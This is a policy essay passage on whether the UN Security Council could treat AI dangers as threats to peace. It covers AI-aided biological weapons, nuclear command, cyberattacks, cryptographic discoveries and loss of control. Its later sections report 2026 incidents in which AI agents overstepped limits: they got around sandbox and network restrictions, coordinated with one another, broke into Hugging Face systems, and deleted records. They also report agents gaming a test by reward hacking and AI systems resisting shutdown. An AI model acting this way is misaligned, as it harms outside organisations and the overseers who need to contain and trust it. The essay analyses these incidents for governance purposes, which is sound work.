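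The General Assembly could at least ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. When the Assembly asked about nuclear weapons, the United States and several European governments wanted the Court to decline the question, which the Americans called vague and abstract. The Court replied in 1996 that it could answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise", and that a question's political side did not stop it from being a legal one. The Court could presumably advise on AI and Article 39 before any crisis occurred, but its opinion would not bind the Security Council.

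### Where AI is a difficult case

A finding about AI must first identify the threat, which can be a general phenomenon rather than a particular crisis. Since 2001 the Council has treated several such phenomena as threats, including international terrorism and the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and it imposed duties on all states in resolutions 1373 and 1540. But those are kinds of conduct that governments already condemn, at least officially, whereas AI is a technology with mostly lawful uses. A finding that AI as such threatens the peace would cover translation software and hospital scanners. A finding about the spread of AI tools for making biological weapons would be much closer to what the Council has done before.

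Timing is harder because Article 39 requires the Council to determine the "existence" of a threat, so the threat must exist now, even if the harm lies in the future. Pavone assigns potential dangers to Chapter VI, which deals with the peaceful settlement of disputes, and reserves Chapter VII for crises already under way. This seems too strict, since a threat is by definition something that has not fully happened, and the Council did not wait for terrorists to use a nuclear weapon before it acted on proliferation. Pobjie suggests a more flexible test, in which a threat to the peace must be both more likely and more damaging than something that merely endangers international peace and security.

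Even under Pobjie's test, it is unclear whether an improbable but enormous catastrophe counts as a threat to the peace. In the United Nations transcript of the September 2025 debate, Bengio says that AI could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. The loss of control he warned of would easily be severe enough to meet the test, but it might not be likely enough, and Pobjie does not say whether greater severity can make up for lower likelihood.

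In 2014 the Council had case counts for the Ebola outbreak and could see how fast they were rising. The Global Observatory reports that by early December the outbreak had caused more than 17,000 cases and 6,000 deaths. The closest equivalent for AI would be an event that had already happened, such as a model copying itself onto servers its developer could not reach. A forecast about systems nobody has built yet would be a much weaker basis for a finding, though it might still justify an investigation.

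The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* argues that the Council was designed for identifiable actors and attributable conduct, whereas AI-enabled conflict often involves private firms and systems that outsiders cannot easily observe. This is a serious problem when the Council has to choose whom to punish, because investigators may trace a cyber operation to a particular network and still not know who directed it. It is less of a problem for finding a threat to the peace, since Article 39 does not require the Council to name a culprit, and the Council named none in the Ebola case.

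Binding orders would normally have to go through governments, because UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Security Council's decisions. The Council can address companies directly, but when it did so in 2014, it only requested that airlines and shipping companies keep serving the countries affected by Ebola. To restrain an AI developer, it would have to order the developer's own government to act, or order other governments to cut off the developer's money and supplies. The order might add little if the home government was already willing to act, and if that government refused, the Council would face the familiar problem of putting pressure on a state.

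### The weaker route

The Council can investigate and make recommendations without finding a threat to the peace. Under Article 34, in Chapter VI, it may investigate any dispute, or "any situation which might lead to international friction", to determine whether it is likely to endanger peace and security. If AI agents built by a company in one country shut down hospitals in another, and the two governments disagreed about whether it was an accident, the Council could investigate, then recommend a way to settle the matter under Article 36.

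Fact-finding would be especially useful for AI, since experts have given the Council conflicting advice. Acting under Chapter VI also has a voting advantage, because Article 27 requires a party to a dispute to abstain from decisions under that chapter, even if it is a permanent member. But the rule refers only to disputes, so a government could try to avoid it by insisting that the incident was a "situation".

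Recommendations, however, do not normally bind anyone. A government might also refuse to let investigators into its laboratories by calling them a domestic matter, because the Charter's exception to that defence covers only enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Pavone considers resolution 2532 such a recommendation and thinks it achieved very little. Fighting increased in several places after the Council demanded a ceasefire, and Nagorno-Karabakh had its worst violence since 1994. Yet he concedes that Chapter VI may be the most logical choice for an "immaterial threat" such as a disease.

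Pobjie sees more potential outside Chapter VII. She relies on the same 1971 International Court of Justice opinion to argue that the Council's general responsibility under Article 24 includes an implied power to make binding decisions that do not involve sanctions or force. If she is right, the Council could require states to report serious AI incidents without first finding a threat to the peace. But she also says it is unclear whether even the 2020 ceasefire demand was binding, which suggests that governments could easily dispute whether a reporting duty was binding.

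### Russia's objection and the missing precedents

Russia's objection to Council debates on AI is partly legal. According to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*, a summary of the December 2024 session, Russia opposed discussing AI as a separate subject in the Council. It voiced its doubts about AI as an overarching theme nine months later. The legal objection is that Article 24 gives the Council responsibility for peace and security, not for every important subject. HIV/AIDS and climate change have met the same objection.

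The objection has some force against a debate on AI in general, for much the same reason that a finding about AI in general would be too broad. It is much weaker when applied to a specific danger. By voting for the Ebola and COVID-19 resolutions, Russia accepted that a natural virus can threaten international peace and security, so it could hardly deny that a virus designed with the help of AI can too.

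The NYU center makes a different criticism. It believes that the Council should deal with AI, but finds AI's implications for Article 39 "underdeveloped" and wants the Council to clarify them. It does not claim that the law prevents the Council from acting. The Council has no agreed criteria for AI and no past finding to build on.

Scholars can suggest criteria, but only governments can give them much legal weight. Pobjie explains that the Council's resolutions help determine what the Charter means, particularly when nobody votes against them and UN members generally accept them. A unanimous finding about one AI-aided weapon would therefore develop the law more than many debates would. Russia's objections can also have a legal effect without a veto, because they are evidence that states do not generally accept a wider reading of the mandate.

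### Lawful is not the same as minimal

The law gives the Council a great deal of freedom, which is a problem for a minimal world organization because Habermas wants a body that cannot widen its own remit. The actual Council can widen its remit whenever it accepts a new kind of threat and other states go along. The National argues that what counts as a threat depends in practice on what suits the five states with a veto. A finding that an AI danger threatens the peace would show that those five were willing to let the Council act, but not that preventing the danger belongs on a minimal organization's short list of tasks.

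The Ebola resolution illustrates the difference. The Council acted lawfully and with almost no opposition. Yet Habermas leaves the containment of epidemics to networks of officials, and an outbreak does not violate anyone's duty to refrain from something, so it does not meet the third of the four conditions, a prohibition shared by people with different moral outlooks. One could reply that in 2014 the Council mostly asked for help, and that a body needs much less authority to ask than to command. That reply would also apply to a resolution asking governments to share reports of AI incidents, but not to an order to close a country's laboratories. The Ebola precedent might help make such an order lawful, but the order's supporters would still have to identify a prohibition that people with very different moral outlooks accept.

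## Are AI-aided weapons and destabilizing AI uses security matters?

Biological and chemical weapons made with AI's help are security matters for a minimal world organization, because nearly all governments have renounced such weapons, however they are made. Among destabilizing uses of AI, the organization has strong reason to address the delegation of nuclear launch decisions to AI and cyberattacks that could shut down a country's hospitals or water supply. It has weaker reason to address autonomous weapons in general and discoveries in cryptography, mainly because there is no agreed prohibition to enforce.

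### Biological and chemical weapons

Biological weapons are hard to make, which helps protect people from them. An attacker needs specialist knowledge, as well as the practical skill that scientists usually learn from colleagues in a laboratory. Someone without the training to read the research literature could use an AI model to understand it, get possible reasons why an experiment failed, and do planning that would otherwise take several experts.

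The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already covers pathogens designed with AI, because it bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", unless their types and quantities have a peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 likewise bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, and it has an inspectorate. Only a handful of states remain outside either treaty.

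Wide membership doesn't prove that governments are sincere. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention and then ran an enormous biological weapons programme. But it hid the programme and denied it, and no government today argues in public that spreading plague is an acceptable way to fight. The ban on biological weapons is about as close as international law comes to Habermas's negative duties, and it meets the third of the four conditions, a shared prohibition.

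Biological weapons easily meet the first two conditions. An attacker in one country could use a model built in another to start an epidemic in a third. Chemical attacks usually have more local effects, but in 2013, after sarin was used in Syria, the Security Council decided that the use of chemical weapons anywhere threatens international peace and security. The Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions also provide for taking serious violations to the Council, so it would not have to widen its mandate to deal with an AI-aided weapon of either kind.

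### How much AI helps with biology

The largest public experiment found that AI gave beginners little benefit. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus. Of these, 76 could use the internet but not AI, and the other 77 could also use the leading models of summer 2025 with the safety filters switched off. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

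This is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

The trial is much weaker evidence that AI made no difference. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have been slightly harmful or considerably helpful. The trial also cannot show how newer models affect success, or how any model affects it for people who already have training. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial was easier than real life in one respect, because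 it gave participants a laboratory and materials.

Anthropic assesses whether its 2026 Claude models could help people with more skill or more money. It first considers whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use *known* chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. In September 2026, Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could do this, and treated the model as if it could. It also considers whether a model could replace one of the few world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a *new* weapon. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not, because the model had few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and a tendency to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus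 5.5 reaches the same conclusions about both kinds of weapon.

The reassuring part of these findings has become less certain. In June, Anthropic called its judgment on Mythos 5 much less clear than for earlier models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 points out that the company's conclusion depends mostly on the model's failures in exercises with human testers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the November model is still below the threshold for new weapons, but is not convinced that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

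The trial and the assessments are consistent with each other, because a model could help a trained biologist considerably but be of little use to someone with no laboratory experience. The evidence does not show that anyone has come close to building a catastrophic weapon with AI, but it gives governments reason to take precautions, since the models keep improving and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

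Some users have already tried to get AI help with dangerous research. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a grant application for work that would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one case involved a foreign military laboratory. However, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), the company could not tell whether the research had a legitimate purpose. Defensive research is lawful, but a neighbouring government unsure of the work's purpose might assume it was for weapons and start its own programme.

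### Nuclear command

A government's nuclear command system detects attacks, helps leaders decide how to respond, and transmits their orders. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If AI software made the same mistake and recommended firing back within minutes, an officer might find the warning harder to dismiss. AI that works well could also add to this danger, because a government has reason to keep its hidden missiles on higher alert if it fears that a rival can use AI to find them.

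Few harms are as grave as a nuclear launch caused by an AI error, and no country can protect itself alone from another's mistake. A shared prohibition is also beginning to form. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Xinhua reports that Guterres told the Council in November 2026 that only human beings should make that decision as long as nuclear weapons exist. The principle is narrow, because it forbids a machine to launch missiles but allows AI in early warning, where a false alarm would begin.

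The fourth condition, that common measures could help, is the most doubtful. Inspectors could hardly examine the software in a nuclear command system without learning secrets its owner would never give up. All five permanent members of the Council have nuclear weapons, so each would be voting on whether to have its own systems inspected. The Council could still endorse the principle of human control and encourage governments to warn one another about malfunctions, but it would have to take their word for what the software does.

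### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. If two hostile armies stationed such weapons along a disputed border, the weapons might exchange fire before any officer decided to fight. Governments may also be more willing to start a war when they expect to lose machines rather than soldiers. Guterres warned that AI could become a "convenient alibi" for avoiding accountability. A government could pass off a deliberate attack as a malfunction, so its enemy might not believe it after a real malfunction.

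These are good reasons for the Council to care about particular autonomous weapons, but not to put all autonomous weapons on its list. Many do no more damage than the arms they replace. States agree that the laws of war, which already forbid attacks on civilians, apply to these weapons, but they have not agreed to ban the weapons themselves.

Some of the disagreement over autonomous weapons is about facts, such as how reliably a machine can tell a soldier from a farmer. But some people believe that a machine should never decide to kill a person, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a soldier, while others think that reducing deaths matters more. Evidence about error rates cannot settle that moral question, and a minimal organization should not settle it for everyone. It could limit itself to reducing the danger of accidental war, for instance by asking rival armies to keep autonomous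 weapons away from a ceasefire line.

### Large-scale cyberattacks

NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 intelligence agencies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months rather than years away. In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, predicted a wave of attacks on hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The following week OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would at first limit the most powerful of these capabilities to trusted testers.

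Reports of actual attacks soon followed these warnings. CyberScoop (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that on November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise in such hacks since September. Newsweek reports that on December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

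The British agency also said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. This counts against treating AI-enabled hacking in general as a matter for the Council. If a hospital can protect itself by installing updates, its own government should be the one to require them. Poorer countries are in a worse position, however, and Security Council Report notes that attackers can use badly protected networks in one country to attack another.

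A cyberattack is most likely to start a war through a mistake about who is responsible. Attackers can disguise their location or leave false clues. In the past, a very sophisticated attack at least suggested that a state was behind it. AI weakens that inference by giving criminals, and perhaps even AI agents that nobody told to attack, some of a state's abilities. A government whose power grid failed during a border crisis might retaliate against the wrong country.

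UN members have endorsed eleven voluntary norms, including one against intentionally damaging critical infrastructure and another against knowingly letting others use their territory for unlawful attacks. By January 2026, according to Security Council Report, 121 states had named officials for other states to contact about a serious incident. Many governments that support these norms also have offensive cyber forces, so they may follow the norms only out of prudence. Even so, the Council could treat an attack that deprives a city of water as a security matter, because it is close enough to acts that governments already condemn. Ordinary fraud and data theft are not close enough to those acts, even if AI makes them much more common.

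### Discoveries that weaken cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets the recipient check who sent them. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described AI-aided attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a reduced version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) said AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, according to PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026).

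Three days later Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also decided to replace their own encryption by the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now.

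A government that could suddenly read its rival's military messages would have a great advantage in a crisis. If it could also forge them, it might send false orders. The rival might strike before its plans were exposed, even if it only suspected a breakthrough. After the December announcements, governments outside the United States had grounds for suspicion, because they knew that Washington had heard about weaknesses whose details were secret. New encryption cannot remove the problem entirely. Chan (2026), in *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

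But finding a mathematical weakness violates no duty. Cryptographers learn which systems to trust by trying to break them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), even considered the timing of the July results ideal, because the world was already moving to new algorithms and AI could help test them. A ban on *exploiting* weaknesses would make more sense than a ban on finding them, but every major power has an intelligence service that exploits them.

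The most useful response is to replace vulnerable encryption, which governments and companies can mostly do without orders from the Council. This work resembles setting telecommunications standards, which Habermas's scheme leaves to networks of officials. The Council would become responsible if the discovery of a vulnerability led to a confrontation between states, but the threat it addressed would then be the confrontation rather than the vulnerability.

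### Is the problem the weapon and not the AI?

A sceptic could accept that AI-aided biological weapons are a security matter and still deny that the mandate needs to cover AI. Murdering people with a pathogen is equally forbidden whether the murderer learned how from a textbook or a chatbot. Treaties already ban biological weapons, so the Council could enforce those treaties without addressing AI.

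The sceptic is right about what is forbidden, which helps a minimal organization because it can act without any new agreement about values. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from developing biological weapons. That duty plausibly includes stopping an AI company from helping someone do so. Resolution 1540 also requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists.

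The Biological Weapons Convention, however, has no inspectorate, because negotiations to create a system of checks collapsed in 2001. Its members have therefore relied partly on the difficulty of making the weapons. If AI makes them easier to make, the ban will need better enforcement to give the same protection. The chemical weapons ban does have inspectors, but they check factories and stockpiles, where they would find out little about what people can learn from an AI model. Treaties that ban the weapons are therefore necessary but probably not sufficient. The objection is weaker still for nuclear command and cyberattacks, which no comparable treaty covers.

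### Banning a use and controlling a technology

The ban Amodei proposed to the Council would forbid one *use* of AI, developing biological weapons. It would not restrict the vast majority of people, who have no wish to make such weapons. Controlling the *technology* would affect everyone who builds or uses it, because nobody can know in advance who will misuse it. It would also require someone to decide which abilities are too dangerous, who may have them, and how much useful work to give up for safety.

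Anthropic has had to make these decisions for its own products. In August 2026 it loosened Claude Fable 5's filters so that they blocked about 85% fewer biology requests, because they were stopping too much harmless work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It kept its restrictions on dual-use work in fields such as virology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a single model with two levels of protection. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research must apply for access to the less restricted Mythos.

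SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) makes similar distinctions in a test of when AI models refuse biology questions. SecureBio wants developers to restrict a narrow group of catastrophic topics, open other risky topics to verified researchers, and leave ordinary biology open to everyone. In practice, which questions models refuse can change over time. For example, one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

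Restricting the catastrophic topics comes close to banning a use, and few people would object. The topics reserved for verified researchers are harder. A country with regular outbreaks of a mosquito-borne virus may want its scientists to have much more AI help with it than a country that sees the virus mainly as a possible weapon. If the Council set the rule, it would choose between medical progress and safety for both countries, and neither country's voters could remove it from office.

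Control also requires far more intrusive supervision. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. An outside authority would need regular access to a company's internal systems to discover such a lapse itself, even where nobody suspected the company or its government of wanting a weapon.

The Council could instead require every government to stop people from using AI to make prohibited weapons, and let each decide how. National parliaments would then make the difficult choices about research and access. But one careless state could still endanger the rest, which is also the gap in Russia's position. Governments with strict rules would therefore have good reason to demand a common minimum standard, and somebody above the national level would have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

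## Is loss of control a security matter when no one attacks?

Loss of control could become a security matter for a minimal world organization, but the known incidents of 2026 were not grave enough to count. In July, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems although nobody had told them to. They did limited damage, and the two companies stopped them without help from any world body. The case for treating loss of control as a security matter would be much stronger if agents kept running in several countries after their developer had tried to shut them down.

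Loss of control fits the Charter's design less well than weapons or cyberattacks do. Under collective security, states promise to act together against any state that attacks another. They have to identify the aggressor, deter it with the threat of a joint response and, if that fails, force it to stop. But an AI system that escapes control may come from a company that has broken no law, in a country whose government intends no harm. The threat of sanctions can't deter an accident, though it might make a government supervise its companies more carefully.

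### The break-in at Hugging Face

An AI agent is a model that can act on a computer, for instance by running programs. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got around both restrictions, exchanged messages, and searched the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, for the answers to their test.

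OpenAI attributes this mainly to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident came from those 198. Most of the agents already had the correct answer by cheating, but carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark it. The break-in did not improve their scores. Some agents wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to take part. Another hesitated, then went ahead after a second agent posted a message that appeared to give permission.

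skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13, including roughly two and a half days inside its systems. According to Fortune (2026), most of these actions failed, and the agents only simulated the destructive ones.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the company's public models. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* adds that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to this kind of test. OpenAI was a victim too, since the agents gained full control of one of its research clusters.

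Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and went to the police before it knew whose agents had broken in. It published its account on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm only on July 19. The company stopped the tests, linked them to the intrusion at Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its role on July 21. It later quarantined the model most responsible and delayed its most advanced training.

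OpenAI could have acted much sooner. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what this meant. They rebuilt the affected service on July 8, and agents were back on the internet the same day. OpenAI also says a monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in.

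### Australia's health records and Anthropic's tests

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed another case on September 23, the day the Security Council met on frontier AI. In June, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public documents belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, as Hopewell (2026) reports in *OpenAI caught in Medicare 'hack', Australian PM reveals*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that the prime minister did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information. Three other government systems may also have been affected, and Albanese complained to Sam Altman about OpenAI's slow disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*. Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show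 delays in Canberra as well.

Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. The tests' instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. In one case, a model downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Unlike OpenAI's agents, each model worked alone, kept to its assigned exercise and did not try to hide what it did. One case occurred in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

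### From misbehaviour to catastrophe

None of this was a catastrophe, so the argument that one could happen relies on extrapolation. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs and which now has 40 experts, considers control lost when people cannot reliably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. The argument depends on capable agents having goals that differ from their instructions, people failing to correct them, and the failure spreading across borders.

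There is good evidence that agents are capable. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports the panel's finding that the length of the tasks they can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. Software that can make thousands of attempts in a few days needs only a few to succeed, so the July attack is still evidence of capability even though its techniques were mostly familiar and most of the attempts failed.

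The claim that the agents had goals that differed from their instructions is more controversial. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the system did exactly what OpenAI had built it to do. They say the company gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They also object to reading a model's written reasoning as the thoughts of a humanlike mind. They consider this corporate misbehaviour and think liability for it is reason enough to act, without appealing to a disputed catastrophe.

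They are right that the company was responsible, and the panel's immediate lesson is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. But a careless company can also have a model that behaves dangerously. Anthropic at first called its own cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation, but it later changed its mind about this explanation. When researchers reran one model with clearer signs that its targets were real, it still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Better test conditions would have prevented the incident without removing the model's tendency to behave this way. Whether the model "believed" anything also does not matter for security, because the damage depends on what it did.

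The evidence that correction failed is weaker. OpenAI's first repair did not work, but its second response did, and the company could end the incident by stopping its own tests. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that merely misbehaves and a "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. The July agents only misbehaved. Rudaw reports that the UN panel had earlier warned that some AI systems had resisted attempts to shut them down and that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking. Still, an AI can resist a shutdown command much more easily than it can keep running after engineers cut off its computers.

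The last step, spread across borders, matters most for a world organization. The panel suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a local failure could spread to other countries. The Australian case shows that an agent can enter a foreign government's systems. But to keep running abroad, an agent would also need suitable computers and either someone to pay for them or a way to use them unnoticed. None of the accounts of these incidents describes a model that kept running beyond its developer's reach.

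*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The panel reasonably adds that stopping the agents in July does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

### Testing the July incident

The incident does not meet the first of the four conditions, grave harm across borders. The agents exposed limited data, and both companies are American. The Australian case crossed a border but apparently caused no grave harm.

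It fails the second condition as well, because the companies contained the agents, and the American government could have ordered OpenAI to stop if they hadn't. Other governments were in a worse position. Australia could secure its own databases better, but it could not inspect or switch off an agent run by an American company, and it did not learn of the intrusion promptly. Australia therefore has a good claim to be warned, but the Council does not yet have a reason to take charge.

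The incident partly meets the third condition, a shared prohibition. Stanciuc reports that Bengio told the Council the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". But laws against breaking into computers are generally aimed at people who do it on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI intended this. A duty not to run an AI system that one cannot stop would fit better. Governments as opposed as France and Russia say that people must stay in control of AI, so this duty might attract wide support. It is less definite than a ban on murder, though, because somebody has to decide how certain developers must be, before running a system, that they can stop it.

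The incident fits the fourth condition best, because common measures could have helped. The panel notes that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to recognize every emerging pattern. If other developers and governments had known what OpenAI observed in May, they might have looked for similar intrusions. Sanctions would not have helped, since OpenAI wanted the agents to stop as much as anyone.

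Article 39 gives a similar result. OpenAI's lack of hostile intent would not have prevented the Council from finding a threat to the peace. But the intrusion was over before the Council could have met, and there had been no unrest or risk of fighting like that it cited for Ebola. The Council could have tried to identify uncontrolled agents in general as a continuing threat. Erin Pobjie's test would then have required it to consider how likely serious harm was, which the UN's own scientists decline to estimate. Even an investigation under Article 34 would have been hard to justify, because Albanese's complaint was against a company, not the United States.

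#### A graver version

Suppose instead that AI agents copied themselves to data centres in a dozen countries, kept running after their developer shut them down at home, and disrupted hospitals and power grids. The harm would be grave and international, and no government could end it by acting only on its own territory. This would meet Article 39's requirement that a threat exist. If governments suspected one another of sending the agents, the accident could also plausibly lead to war.

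Even with no aggressor at the start, a government might soon do wrong by refusing to disconnect the machines on its territory, perhaps because it hoped to study the model or use it. The Council would then face a familiar kind of case, in which a state knowingly shelters something dangerous to others. It could order the government to act and impose sanctions if the government refused. A shared prohibition on sheltering an escaped system is much easier to imagine than one on causing the accident.

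The July incident was too small for the Council. But the fourth condition becomes harder to meet as incidents get worse, because resolutions and sanctions may be useless once a system can evade every attempt to stop it.

### Three models for danger without an enemy

Governments already have at least three ways of dealing with dangers that nobody intends. An escaped AI system resembles an epidemic in how it might spread, a nuclear accident in where it starts, and cross-border pollution in who is responsible.

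Under the International Health Regulations, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak as a possible international emergency. The WHO can declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it can't compel governments to follow them. A world body on this model would collect reports of AI incidents, warn everyone and send experts to countries that asked for them. Its Council would become involved only if an incident threatened the stability of states, as the UN Security Council did with Ebola.

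The great advantage of the disease-reporting system is that a government can report an outbreak without admitting wrongdoing. Its weakness is that reporting can still harm the country that does it. When South Africa reported the Omicron coronavirus variant in November 2021, other countries quickly banned flights from the region. A government might likewise hesitate to report an AI incident if doing so meant that foreign customers stopped buying from its companies. Unlike a virus, an escaped AI model also has a developer who knows, or should know, what it was doing.

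**Nuclear accidents.** After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the accident for more than two days, by which time monitors in Sweden had detected the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated one treaty that requires states to notify others of accidents whose radiation could affect them, and another that covers emergency help. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, states report on their nuclear plants and question one another about them, but each state remains responsible for the safety of plants on its territory.

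Nuclear safety is a closer comparison for AI, because a reactor, like a data centre, is a known place with a lawful operator and a government that can inspect it. A world body would run the warning system, help write safety standards and organize reviews, but could not close any facility. However, engineers understand reactors much better than anyone understands frontier models, so standards for AI would rest on weaker science. Shutting down one site also might not be enough, because a model, unlike a reactor, could be running elsewhere.

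**The duty to prevent cross-border harm.** In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that fumes from a private smelter had caused to property in the United States, and it imposed controls on the smelter. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters badly damaged two British warships and killed sailors. The judges could not establish who had laid the mines, but they found it sufficient that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. They held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts against the rights of others.

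This duty fits the case of a lawful company whose product goes wrong. It requires a state to take proper care, not to guarantee that no harm happens. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, defined this care for hazardous but lawful activities in draft articles in 2001. Under the articles, governments should authorize such activities in advance, have the risks assessed, and notify the countries that might suffer. The articles explicitly cover a low probability of disastrous harm, the kind of risk that Pobjie's test leaves unclear. But they are not a treaty, and they apply to harm through physical consequences, so a government could dispute whether they cover software that steals data.

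A world body on this model would decide whether a state had taken proper care, and could put pressure on one that refused to do so. The UN Security Council played a part in such a dispute in 1947, when it recommended that Britain and Albania take the Corfu Channel case to the International Court of Justice.

Preventing cross-border harm is the best of these models for a minimal organization, because it rests on a negative duty not to let one's territory become a source of injury to others. Each government stays free to choose how it supervises its companies. But courts usually assess care after the damage. Liability also applies after the damage, although Tucker and colleagues are right that it can encourage caution beforehand. They quote the UN panel's concern that some losses may be too large for a single firm to cover, and no payment could make up for a permanent loss of human control.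 The duty therefore needs early warnings like those the health and nuclear systems provide. A technical body can issue them, and the Council would be needed mainly when a government hid an incident or refused to deal with it.

### Fear and early action

Delangue, as the head of Hugging Face, had more reason than most to describe the incident in frightening terms, but he warned the Council that frightening stories about AI should not drive decisions about the technology, according to Xinhua. He still took the attack seriously. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that in July he called it unprecedented and asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence.

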